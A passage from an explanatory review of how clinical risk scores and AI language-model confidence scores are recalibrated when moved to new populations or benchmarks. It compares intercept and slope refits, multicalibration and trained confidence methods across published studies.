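The epidemiologist replaces only terms inside the square brackets, and these are the same for every patient. Replacing them therefore adds the same constant to every prediction on this scale, much as a new intercept does on the logit scale. The two scales are nearly the same at low risks. A researcher with follow-up data could estimate the constant directly, but splitting it into a disease rate and a set of averages lets the epidemiologist use published statistics.

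In the Chinese cohort, the replacement made the predictions substantially more accurate. Chan, Wun and colleagues (2004), in *An appraisal of the calibrated Framingham equation for Chinese*, noted that the hazard ratios in the two cohorts did not differ significantly, as the method requires. But they found that the calibrated equation gave women over 52 a higher coronary risk than men of the same age. They suspected that women's risk rises too steeply after menopause for the equation to fit. They had hoped to make a version for Hong Kong, but the local data on disease rates and risk factors were too poor.

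### Rescaling a whole region

Most countries have no cohort like the Chinese one, so the WHO charts take their disease rates from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how often diseases occur around the world and uses statistical models where direct counts are missing. Kaptoge and colleagues used its rates of heart attack and stroke for each age group and sex in 21 regions, and took average risk factor levels from another international collaboration.

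For each age group, the model gives a ten-year risk for a person with average risk factors. The disease rates also imply a ten-year risk. For example, a yearly rate of 1% implies a risk of about 9.6% over ten years. Rescaling adjusts the model's figure to match the one implied by the disease rates. Because the rates are specific to each age group, rescaling can also change how steeply risk rises with age, which a single new baseline cannot do.

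Cardiovascular risk differs greatly between regions. A 60-year-old male smoker without diabetes, with a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg and a cholesterol level of 5 mmol/L, has a ten-year risk of 11% in Andean Latin America and 30% in central Asia.

Kaptoge and colleagues rescaled the risks of heart disease and stroke separately before combining them, which answers one objection to keeping the coefficients. Stroke is more common relative to heart disease in Asia than in the West, so high blood pressure should weigh more in Asian scores, according to *Cardiovascular risk assessment tools in Asia*. In the WHO model for men, an extra 20 mm Hg of blood pressure multiplies the rate of stroke by 1.56 but that of coronary events by only 1.30. An extra 1 mmol/L of cholesterol multiplies the rate of stroke by 1.03 and that of coronary events by 1.26. Where stroke makes up more of the total risk,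 blood pressure therefore counts for more and cholesterol for less. Two patients can change places in the ranking from one region to another even though the coefficients are the same.

SCORE2, which the European Society of Cardiology adopted in 2021, uses a similar method. Its coefficients come from 45 European cohorts with 677,684 people. The developers took cardiovascular death rates from the WHO and converted them to rates of fatal and non-fatal events combined, using multipliers estimated from representative data in each region. They then grouped European countries into four risk regions, from low to very high. *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* reports an external validation in 1,133,181 people from 15 European countries.

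A rescaled score can only be as accurate as the rates used to rescale it. Kaptoge and colleagues found that their predictions fell within the uncertainty range of the Global Burden of Disease estimates, but this mostly confirms that the rescaling worked as intended. The stronger check compared predicted and observed five-year risks in the only nationally representative validation cohort, from New Zealand, and the two agreed well. The researchers point out that the regional rates probably include some repeat events, which would make predictions too high, and some people already taking preventive drugs, which would make them too low.

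### How much a new level achieves

The largest comparison, *Equalization of four cardiovascular risk algorithms after systematic recalibration* (Pennells, Kaptoge and colleagues, 2019), covers 360,737 people in 86 studies from 22 countries. It tested four scores from prevention guidelines: the Framingham score, SCORE (the predecessor of SCORE2), the American Pooled Cohort Equations and the Reynolds score. After recalibration, every score classed between 22% and 24% of people as high risk. With the original scores, doctors would have had to start 44 to 51 high-risk people on statins to prevent one cardiovascular event, compared with 37 to 39 after recalibration.

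Four teams built these scores from different patients and partly different risk factors, yet a simple recalibration made the scores almost interchangeable. This suggests that most of the practical difference between them was in the level of risk they predicted. It does not show that they ranked people as well as a locally built score could have.

Resetting the level can also leave large errors, and the Chinese version of Framingham's score is an early example. Liu and colleagues took the new baseline from the same cohort in which they evaluated the result. When other researchers applied recalibrated Framingham models in a separate Chinese study, *Estimation of 10-year risk of fatal and nonfatal ischemic cardiovascular diseases*, the models overestimated coronary risk by about 97% in men and 228% in women.

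One reason may be that risk varies too much across China for a single level to fit. China-PAR, a score built from Chinese cohorts, underestimated five-year risk by 20% in men and 40% in women in Yinzhou, in the south-east. Li and colleagues tested it over ten years in 79,497 people from the Kailuan community in northern China. Among women, it predicted nearly twice as many events as occurred, and among men about a fifth too many. Any constant that corrected the error in one place would make it worse in the other.

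Even with local data, replacing the baseline corrects only the average. Li and colleagues recalibrated three scores on 60% of the Kailuan participants and tested them on the rest. They first replaced the baseline and the averages, and then, in a second version, also fitted a slope. Results for two of the scores show when the slope matters:

| | Observed events per predicted event | Calibration slope | Average gap between predicted and observed risk |
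|---|---|---|---|
| **Pooled Cohort Equations, men** | | | |
| Original | 0.65 | 0.65 | 3.6 points |
| New baseline and averages | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.5 points |
| Slope fitted too | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.3 points |
| **China-PAR, women** | | | |
| Original | 0.52 | 0.96 | 2.6 points |
| New baseline and averages | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.3 points |
| Slope fitted too | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.3 points |

The original scores' figures are for the whole cohort. China-PAR had the larger error in level, but its slope in women was already close to 1, so the replacement was enough. The American equations' predictions for men were too extreme even after the replacement. They were still too high for high-risk men, whom doctors are most likely to treat.

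Li and colleagues also cite a study of 11,169 rural adults in northern China in which the American equations underestimated risk by 76% in men and 88% in women. After recalibration, they underestimated it by more than 80% in both. Recalibrating with the correct local event rate would have brought the average prediction close to the observed rate, so an error this large suggests that the inputs used for recalibration did not match conditions in these villages.

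SCORE2 and its variants have had mixed results in recent tests. *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction in Older Adults* (Colantonio and Bittner, 2025) describes a test of SCORE2-OP, the version for people aged 70 and over, on primary care patients in Barcelona. With the rescaling for low-risk countries, SCORE2-OP predicted 6% too many events in men but 23% too few in women. The men and women were from the same region, so raising or lowering predictions for everyone there could not have corrected both errors.

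In Singapore, *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* (2026) compared the Asia-Pacific version of SCORE2 with a local Framingham score and a recalibrated version of the Pooled Cohort Equations. All three ranked people fairly well, with overall c-statistics between 0.73 and 0.81, but their calibration was less consistent. The recalibrated Pooled Cohort Equations were better calibrated than the originals but still miscalibrated for Chinese men and women and for Malay women. Their calibration-in-the-large ranged from −0.479 to 0.260, so their predictions were too high for some groups and too low for others.

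Two rescaled scores can also disagree. *Regional variations in cardiovascular risk predictions* (2025) applied three scores to 86,430 people from health surveys in 53 countries. The average predicted ten-year risk was 7.75% with the WHO model, 3.72% with SCORE2 and 12.42% with Framingham. The WHO model and SCORE2 both predict fatal and non-fatal cardiovascular events, so at least one must be far off for these people. The surveys did not follow anyone over time, so they can't show which. SCORE2's four regions describe Europe, so it is the more doubtful choice elsewhere.

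All these cases concern calibration, but a few studies also cast doubt on the ranking. In one analysis, the original SCORE predicted three to eight times as many events in Eastern Europe as were observed. Tillmann, Läll and colleagues (2020), in *Development and validation of two SCORE-based cardiovascular risk prediction models*, refitted its coefficients as well as its baseline on 14,598 people from Russia, Poland and the Czech Republic. In a separate Estonian cohort, the c-statistic rose from 0.832 to 0.851. Replacing the baseline alone could not have changed the ranking, so part of the original coefficients' fit did not carry over to Eastern Europe. The gain was small, though, and the Estonian cohort had only 91 cardiovascular deaths. The refitted model also included a third smoking category and a nonlinear effect of cholesterol, so the improvement did not come from new hazard ratios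 alone.

Among the older Americans studied in *Framingham Risk Score and Alternatives for Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease*, the Framingham score had a c-statistic of only 0.58, not much better than chance. Refitting the coefficients on these people improved the predicted risks but hardly changed the ranking. The usual risk factors, however a score weights them, apparently distinguish poorly between people in their seventies, and resetting the level cannot improve the ranking.

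### The prior-odds correction

The equivalent for an AI classifier keeps the model's scores and replaces the base rate. On the logit scale, the correction is

logit(p_target) = logit(p_source) − logit(base rate, source) + logit(base rate, target)

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a benchmark, where its confidence is well calibrated, and 50% of the time in a new setting. An answer with 0.90 confidence has odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by the benchmark's base-rate odds of 4 to 1 gives 2.25 to 1. Multiplying by the new setting's odds of 1 to 1 leaves that unchanged, so the adjusted confidence is 0.69. The same adjustment lowers 0.80 to 0.50 and 0.99 to 0.96.

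The correction follows from Bayes' rule. The 2.25 is a likelihood ratio, meaning that a confidence of 0.90 is 2.25 times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones on the benchmark. The correction keeps this ratio and replaces the benchmark's base rate with the new one in the odds. In the two-parameter map, this gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.39. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it changes only the slope. A developer with labelled answers from the new setting can fit the intercept instead of calculating it.

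The formula assumes pure label shift, meaning that confidence scores are distributed as they were on the benchmark, both among correct answers and among wrong ones. Suppose 36% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones on the benchmark have a confidence of 0.90, which gives the ratio of 2.25. In the new setting, the questions are misleading, and 36% of wrong answers now have this confidence too. A score of 0.90 then no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and only half of the answers with that score are correct, but the formula still gives 0.69.

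*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to models that predict, before laboratory testing is finished, whether an infection will resist an antibiotic. The data came from four American medical centres. Resistance may be more or less common at other hospitals, so the web application lets users enter the local rate, for example from an antibiogram (a hospital's summary of how often bacteria resist each drug).

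To test this, the researchers trained models on three of the centres, calibrated them on other data from the same three, and applied them to the fourth. They repeated this with each centre as the fourth, which gave 20 combinations of centre and model. The correction lowered the expected calibration error in 15 of them and reduced the average from 0.044 to 0.033. In five combinations, the resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points. The correction lowered the error in four of those five, and their average fell from 0.061 to 0.037.

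Differences between the four centres were modest, so Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also resampled the predictions to simulate other resistance rates. At a rate of 40%, the correction lowered the median error from 0.20 to 0.06. The resampling changed only the proportions of resistant and susceptible cases and left the scores within each group alone, so label shift was guaranteed. Real hospitals may differ in other ways too, so the smaller improvements between the actual centres are a better guide to what a user can expect. Even those improvements may be larger than a user would get, because the researchers used the fourth centre's true resistance rate for the same cases, while a user would have to rely on figures from earlier patients. Cao's adjustment for the coding agents had the same weakness, because it used each agent's true success rate.

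Death registers and hospital records often already provide local rates of heart attack and stroke, whether or not any doctor has used a risk score. Laboratories keep similar counts of resistant bacteria. Most AI deployments have no comparable count of how often the answers are right. Someone who gets wrong legal advice from a chatbot may never find out, and may not tell the developer. If the developer in the example above guessed an accuracy of 65% when the true figure was 50%, the corrected confidence would be 0.81 instead of 0.69. Some methods try to estimate the base rate from unlabelled data, but checking a sample of answers is more direct. It would also give the developer labels from the new setting, which could be used to test the assumption of label shift.

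## The view that a better confidence signal carries over without refitting

The corrections described so far keep the score and change only the probabilities attached to it. Some researchers think a recalibration map fails in a new setting because the score leaves out something that differs between the two settings. They argue that a score that included the missing information would stay calibrated without refitting.

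In the earlier example, a model gave 0.8 confidence to both arithmetic answers, 90% of which were right, and legal answers, 60% of which were right. If the score also reflected the kind of question, a map could give 0.9 to arithmetic answers and 0.6 to legal ones, and both would stay correct whatever the mix of questions. But if the legal questions became harder, 0.6 would be too high, unless the score also reflected difficulty.

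### Adding predictors to a risk score

In medicine, the equivalent of improving the confidence signal is adding predictors to the risk score. QRISK2, a British score, includes the patient's ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation. If people in poor districts have more heart disease than their blood pressure and cholesterol suggest, a score that omits deprivation will predict too few events there and too many in rich districts.

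However, QRISK2's good calibration in Britain is weak evidence for the view. Its developers built it from British patient records, so its predicted risks were at the right level for Britain from the start. It also ranked patients very slightly worse than NICE Framingham.

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations are a newer example. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, a review of American blood pressure guidance, reports that, compared with earlier equations, they drop race as a predictor and add kidney function. Doctors can also enter a measure of blood sugar, a urine test for kidney damage and an index of social deprivation. The data came from 3.2 million adults between 1992 and 2022.

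*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared PREVENT with the older Pooled Cohort Equations in 298,276 American patients. In every racial and ethnic group, the older equations had calibration slopes well below 1, while PREVENT's were close to 1. The c-statistics were similar, so PREVENT improved calibration but not discrimination.

Another American validation was less favourable. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* found that the ratio of predicted to observed cardiovascular events was 0.84 for white patients, 1.06 for Filipino patients, 1.29 for Chinese patients and 1.39 for Korean patients. Perfect calibration would give 1, so the equation underestimated risk in white patients and overestimated it in the other three groups. Adding the optional measures to the equation raised the c-statistic only from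 0.764 to 0.767 in white patients and lowered it from 0.748 to 0.745 in Korean patients.

In the Kailuan community in northern China, Li and colleagues found that PREVENT predicted women's risk almost correctly but underestimated men's by 29%. The older Pooled Cohort Equations had overestimated men's risk by 35%. PREVENT ranked these men and women by risk about as well as China-PAR, which, unlike PREVENT, has no kidney measure.

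PREVENT's better calibration in the United States may therefore come more from its newer patients than from its added predictors. The unchanged c-statistics do not settle this, because deprivation may vary too little within one clinic to change how its patients rank by risk, yet still explain why two clinics have different rates of disease. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to fit a model with the old predictors to the new data, then test both it and PREVENT in a new place.

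American doctors are already switching to PREVENT. The 2026 guideline on blood lipids recommends it and also sets new risk thresholds. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* applied the new rules to 6,098 people in a long-running American cohort. The share recommended statins fell from 55.2% to 50.4%. Of those who lost the recommendation, 4.9% had a cardiovascular event, not much below the 6.0% in the whole cohort.

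### Calibration within many groups

Multicalibration is a general version of the same idea from computer science. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the concept in 2018 in work on fairness, where the groups might be defined by age, sex and race. For a language model, they might be defined by question topic.

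Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, define the calibration error of a predictor f in a group g as

K(f, g) = Σᵥ Pr[f(x) = v | x in g] · (v − uᵥ)²

where v runs over the confidence values that the predictor gives, and uᵥ is the observed frequency of correct answers among the cases in g with confidence v. The predictor is multicalibrated to a tolerance α if K(f, g) is at most α divided by the group's share of all cases. The requirement is therefore looser for rare groups.

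A simple algorithm turns an existing score into a multicalibrated one:

1. For every group and every confidence value v, find the observed frequency u of correct answers.
2. Choose the combination of group and value, called a patch, for which (share of all cases in the patch) × (v − u)² is largest.
3. Change v to u for the cases in that patch.
4. Repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

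If half the questions are arithmetic and half are legal, and every answer has a confidence of 0.8, the legal patch has a value of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.02 and the arithmetic patch 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9)² = 0.005. The algorithm first lowers the confidence of the legal answers to 0.6 and then, if the tolerance is tight enough, raises that of the arithmetic answers to 0.9. Each step lowers the Brier score by exactly the value of the patch it corrects.

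The algorithm can only correct errors that show up in the chosen groups. Extra groups usually help, but Fedorova and colleagues construct an example where adding a group worsens the final Brier score. In that example, the largest patch gives two different kinds of case the same confidence, and the algorithm cannot separate them again using the remaining groups.

Multicalibration matters for deployment because of a result that Kim and colleagues published in 2022 and called universal adaptability. As *Multi-CATE* (2024) explains it, a predictor built on one dataset can estimate the average outcome with little bias under a broad class of shifts that nobody knew about when building it. The core of the argument is short. Let w(x) be how many times more common a case x is in the target than in the source. Then

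average of (Y − f) in the target = average of w(x) · (Y − f(x)) in the source

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multicalibration makes the average of Y − f close to zero within every group. If w is a weighted sum of the groups, the right-hand side is also close to zero. In the example, moving from half legal questions to nine in ten gives w = 1.8 for legal questions and 0.2 for arithmetic, so two groups are enough.

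The equation requires pure covariate shift and groups that capture the change in the mix, at least approximately. According to *HappyMap* (2023), when the groups capture only part of the change, the predictor still does about as well as the best reweighting of the source data that those groups allow, even though the developer has no target data to estimate the weights from.

Kim and colleagues' guarantee covers only the average outcome in the target, so it gives mean calibration but not moderate calibration. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the theory to the transfer of multicalibration itself, but again only under covariate shift.

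If the chance of a correct answer also changes, the requirements become much harder to meet. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) proves a guarantee for this case, but it requires groups that depend on the outcomes as well as the inputs and cover every way the target can differ from the source. A developer would need to anticipate how the relation between questions and correct answers will change. Before an election, for example, nobody can identify the questions whose answers it will change.

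### Twelve transfers between benchmarks

Fedorova and colleagues also ran the most direct test of this view on a language model. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before answering, on four benchmarks. The model correctly answered 83% of the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU and 75% of those in MMLU-Pro, a harder version. It was right on 62% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and 21% of the questions in PopQA, which asks for facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure.

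To get a raw score, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". They then fitted several corrections. The simplest was histogram binning, which sorts raw scores into bins and replaces each score with the observed accuracy in its bin. The others used the patching algorithm, with groups based on the question's topic, the model's written reasoning, or both.

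For the reasoning groups, a larger model, Google's Gemma4-31B, read each reasoning text and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the text expresses uncertainty, treats several answers as plausible or checks a step independently. Gemma's input did not include the raw score or whether the answer was correct.

Correction by topic missed errors in one set of MMLU questions, on computer security. Answers with a corrected confidence of 70–80% had an average confidence of 76.1%, and 74.7% of them were right. But where the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, so overconfidence in the first group nearly cancelled out underconfidence in the second.

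Fedorova and colleagues then fitted each correction on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to the other three, which gave twelve transfers. The table shows the Brier scores. The last column shows the score from giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the true accuracy on the target benchmark. For an accuracy of p, that score is p(1 − p).

| Fitted on → used on | Raw score | Simple map | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Always the target's base rate |
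|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.139 |
| PopQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.139 |
| MMLU → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.186 |
| TriviaQA → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| PopQA → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.323 | 0.186 |
| MMLU → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.236 |
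| MMLU-Pro → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.236 |
| PopQA → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.236 |
| MMLU → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.166 |
| MMLU-Pro → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| TriviaQA → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.166 |

The simple map did worse than the raw score in five transfers, all to or from PopQA. The map fitted on PopQA failed most clearly. It lowers confidence sharply because most of the model's answers on PopQA are wrong, and it does the same on MMLU, where most answers are right. It scored 0.439 on MMLU, compared with 0.137 for a map fitted on MMLU.

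Even 0.137 is barely better than the 0.139 from always stating the base rate. The raw score carried little information about which MMLU answers were right, so no map of it could have done much better. In the twelve transfers, the simple map never beat the base rate.

The reasoning groups beat the target's base rate in eight of the twelve transfers, while the topic groups beat it in one. The reasoning groups also had a lower Brier score than the topic groups in all twelve. They failed to beat the base rate in the four transfers between PopQA and the two MMLU benchmarks, where the accuracies differ by more than 50 percentage points. From PopQA to MMLU, their Brier score was 0.240, slightly worse than with no correction. The base rate is a demanding comparison for a developer who has no labels from the target and so doesn't know its accuracy, but a confidence score that does worse is less useful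 than that one number.

The researchers suggest that topics fitted on one benchmark may describe another benchmark's questions poorly, while the questions about the reasoning keep their meaning. Their MMLU results support this. In all six topics shown, among answers with a raw score above 90%, the simple map was overconfident when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and underconfident when it did not, so a correction for expressed uncertainty learned from one topic should help with others. On a harder benchmark, more of the reasoning should express uncertainty, which would lower the average confidence without any new labels.

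Using the reasoning and topic groups together gave the lowest Brier score on all four benchmarks when fitting and testing used the same benchmark. But in eleven of the twelve transfers to a different benchmark, adding the topic groups gave a worse score than using the reasoning groups alone.

Fedorova and colleagues also measured calibration error within topics, which shows roughly how much of each gain came from calibration. When fitting and testing both used MMLU, replacing the simple map with the reasoning groups cut the Brier score by 0.024 but the calibration error by only 0.001, so nearly all of the gain was in discrimination. With fitting on PopQA and testing on MMLU, the same change cut the Brier score by 0.199 and the calibration error by 0.191, so nearly all of the gain was in calibration. With fitting on MMLU-Pro and testing on MMLU, where the accuracies are close, the calibration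 error did not change and the gain was again in discrimination.

The results also depend on the model that reads the reasoning. When the small Qwen3-4B replaced Gemma, the reasoning groups scored 0.127 on MMLU, no better than the topic groups. The transfers used only Gemma, which is about four times the size of the model it helped assess. In a separate test on detecting unsafe responses, the original ten questions had a worse Brier score than topics (0.118 against 0.107).

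### Confidence trained on one task and tested on others

A developer can also train a new score instead of adding groups to an existing one. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compares an existing score with a new one under the same procedure. The method works without an answer key. It samples two answers to each question, records whether they agree, and learns to predict agreement from a single answer. One version fits an isotonic map on the model's token probabilities. The other first trains a new score on the model's internal state, then fits the map on that score.

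Without a shift, the recalibrated token probabilities had a lower average ECE than the trained score, 0.069 against 0.083. The researchers tested transfer between languages, between two maths benchmarks, and among three sets of science and general questions. Averaged over these transfers, the trained score had the lower ECE, 0.110 against 0.134. In the maths transfers, recalibrating the token probabilities raised their ECE from 0.101 to 0.140, while the trained score had an ECE of 0.095. A developer who chose between the two methods only by their ECE on the original benchmark would have picked the one that transferred worse.

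The trained score was still not very good on the science and general questions, where its Brier score was 0.244, barely better than the 0.25 for always giving 50% confidence.

Another approach trains the language model itself to state better probabilities. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to give one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The model earns more reward the closer the first is to its success rate over several attempts at the question, and the closer the second is to 1 if this particular answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 maths problems, then tested the second confidence on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models nearly always got wrong.

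| Model and task | Accuracy | ECE before → after training | AUROC before → after training | Brier score after training | Always the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
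| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

The 30B model's results on GPQA and TriviaQA are the best support for the view in these experiments. Training on maths improved both its calibration and its discrimination on unrelated questions, and its Brier scores were well below those from always stating the base rate. On GPQA, the 7B model's calibration improved but its AUROC did not change, and its confidence was still slightly worse than stating the base rate. On SimpleQA, both models were still badly overconfident, with Brier scores more than three times that of the base rate.

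Finlay and colleagues also trained versions with the two targets swapped, fitting the confidence after the answer to the success rate of all the attempts. The 7B swapped model was slightly better calibrated than the original on the maths test (ECE 0.024 against 0.028), but worse on all three other tasks, including SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296). Here too, choosing by the maths test would have meant picking the method that transferred worse.

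In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate network, CoCal, to read a language model's internal states, without changing the model itself. They trained CoCal on the answers, including early mistakes, that Qwen3-8B produced while learning to solve about 40,000 maths problems. They then applied it to five sets of factual questions, on which the language model's accuracy was 31%, compared with 64% on the maths tests.

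The average ECE hardly changed, at 0.103 on maths and 0.104 on the factual questions for one version of the network. On SQuAD, one of the factual sets, average confidence was 35% and accuracy 32%, so the network had lowered its confidence by about the right amount without any labels from the new task. On WebQuestions, an easier set, its confidence was too low, averaging 44% when accuracy was 57%.

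Discrimination transferred less well. The AUROC of the version that ranked answers best fell from 0.896 on maths to 0.726 on the factual questions. This result may satisfy someone who wants to know how far to trust the system overall, but it makes the confidence signal much less useful for finding wrong answers.

The breadth of the training data seems to matter. When the researchers trained the same network only on answers from the finished model, its ECE rose from 0.120 on maths to 0.176 on the factual questions. Simpler maps can also be fitted on broader data, for instance one temperature on several pooled domains, though this adds no information to the score.

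Other results count against the view. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, tested TAC, a small neural network that turns one existing score into a probability of being correct. It is a recalibration map with a flexible shape and adds no new signal. They compared it with CUE, an earlier method that also takes in a numerical representation of the text from another language model. The test covered ten confidence scores from one 8-billion-parameter model on three sets of factual questions:

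| Average change from the raw scores | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TAC, same dataset | −21.9 points | +3.8 points |
| CUE, same dataset | −14.0 points | +7.3 points |
| TAC, new dataset | −13.9 points | +0.2 points |
| CUE, new dataset | −10.3 points | −0.2 points |

On the original dataset, CUE's extra information improved the ranking more than TAC did. On a new dataset this advantage disappeared, and the plain map was better calibrated. Both methods still reduced calibration error there, probably because the raw scores were so poor, with an average ECE of about 0.3, that even a map fitted on a different dataset could improve them.

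*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports a clearer failure. The study trained predictors to estimate, before the model answers, the confidence that a probe would give after the answer. The predictors carried over to new datasets within the same domain, such as from some factual benchmarks to another, but did substantially worse across domains, such as from factual questions to maths. The study balanced its data so that neither correct nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any dataset. Large differences in base rate, the main cause of the poor transfer to and from PopQA, therefore cannot explain this failure. The relation between the model's internal state and its correctness must have differed between domains.

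CoCal's network also reads internal states, but it stayed calibrated when moved from maths to factual questions. At least two differences between the studies could explain this. CoCal's network reads the state after the model has answered, when there is more evidence about whether the answer is right. It was also trained on tens of thousands of problems, while the predictors in the other study's transfer tests had at most 500 training examples.

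## The view that the cause of miscalibration should be found before anything is refitted

A hospital that finds a risk score predicting too many events can correct it quickly by fitting a new intercept or slope to its own records. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue that the hospital should first find out why the predictions were wrong, and they call any refit that skips this step "reflexive". One of their examples is the 2001 recalibration of the Framingham equations for several American ethnic groups, in which the researchers did not discuss why the original equations had failed for these groups. Giving a group its own intercept also amounts to adding a coefficient for race, which medical researchers tend to avoid unless they have a strong causal reason.

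### Why the cause matters

Swaminathan and colleagues imagine a score for the recurrence of cancer after surgery. Hospital A builds it, and Hospital B finds it badly calibrated, because pathologists at the two hospitals grade tumours differently, and refits it. If Hospital B's grading is unusual, most other hospitals will get worse predictions from the refitted score than from the original. If Hospital A's grading is the unusual one, the refitted score is better for most. If both methods are common, each hospital should choose the version that matches its own pathologists' grading. And if Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the refitted score will soon be wrong even at Hospital B. The validation data could look the same in all these cases, so Hospital B cannot tell from the calibration statistics alone which one it is in.

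Real scores have had similar problems. PCPTRC, a calculator for prostate cancer risk, predicted too few cancers in later groups of men. Its developers used data from a screening trial that asked every participant about family history, so a man could count as having one because a distant relative had a harmless tumour in old age. Clinic records tend to mention family history only when a close relative had an aggressive cancer at a young age, so the same entry indicates a higher risk in a clinic than it did in the trial. Doctors had also begun to take twelve tissue samples per biopsy instead of six, which probably finds more cancers. A new intercept would raise the prediction for every man. That may suit the change in biopsies, but the difference in family history justifies a higher prediction only for men with a recorded family history.

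Sometimes the cause is a difference in how the outcome is defined. A score for cardiometabolic disease predicted too many cases in an Australian study, partly because the study defined cardiovascular disease differently from the data used to develop the score. The obvious fix is to count the same diseases in both.

For an AI system, the prompt can matter in the same way as the family history question, since the scores that Ghosh and colleagues tested depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. If a system becomes miscalibrated after someone rewords the request for a probability, the developer could restore the old wording instead of refitting the map. This would need no new labels and would keep a map that had already passed its tests.

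Swaminathan and colleagues also think that knowing the cause saves work. A clinic that records family history in the usual way can expect the same error in PCPTRC without running its own validation study. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and testing a score separately in each would be very expensive. The meaning of "local" is also unclear, since patients in London probably differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. Similarly, Hu (2024), writing about fairness in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that a person belongs to many groups at once, so calibration within one of them does not settle what a score means for that person.

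### A delirium score in eight intensive care units

One of Swaminathan and colleagues' own examples shows how hard it can be to find the cause. PRE-DELIRIC predicts whether a patient in intensive care will develop delirium, a state of acute confusion, from ten facts recorded in the first 24 hours. Its developers used data from Dutch patients. *Recalibration of the Delirium Prediction Model for ICU Patients (PRE-DELIRIC)* (van den Boogaard, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2014) tested it on 1,824 patients in eight units in six other countries. The model still ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77, but its high predictions were much too high. The researchers multiplied the logit of every prediction by 0.47 and then subtracted 1.05. This lowers a predicted risk of 90% to 50% and one of 50% to 26%, but hardly changes one of 10%.

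According to Swaminathan and colleagues, differences in admission policies and sedation could explain the overestimation. In the original study, van den Boogaard and colleagues mention these only as possibilities. They had collected no data that could explain the differences, and declined to speculate further.

Another possible cause is error in the diagnoses. Nurses identified delirium with a bedside test, and most units checked some of the results against an expert's. The Belgian unit, which supplied 31% of the patients, did no such checks. Its patients had the highest average severity score of the eight groups, but only 15% of them were diagnosed with delirium, compared with 37% at a unit in Kent. If the Belgian nurses missed cases, some of the overprediction was an error in the outcome data, and the refit built that error into the score. The researchers tried reweighting the data in case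 this unit had biased the result, but calibration got worse, so it is still unclear whether missed cases explain some of the overprediction.

Later evidence complicates the sedation explanation. In *Validation of PREdiction of DELIRium in ICu patients (PRE-DELIRIC) model*, half of the 1,775 sedated patients developed delirium, and the score predicted too few cases among those with predicted risks between 12% and 60%. Sedation may well affect calibration, but knowing that a hospital sedates many patients would not be enough to predict whether the score will overestimate or underestimate risk there.

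### The dispute over the Pooled Cohort Equations

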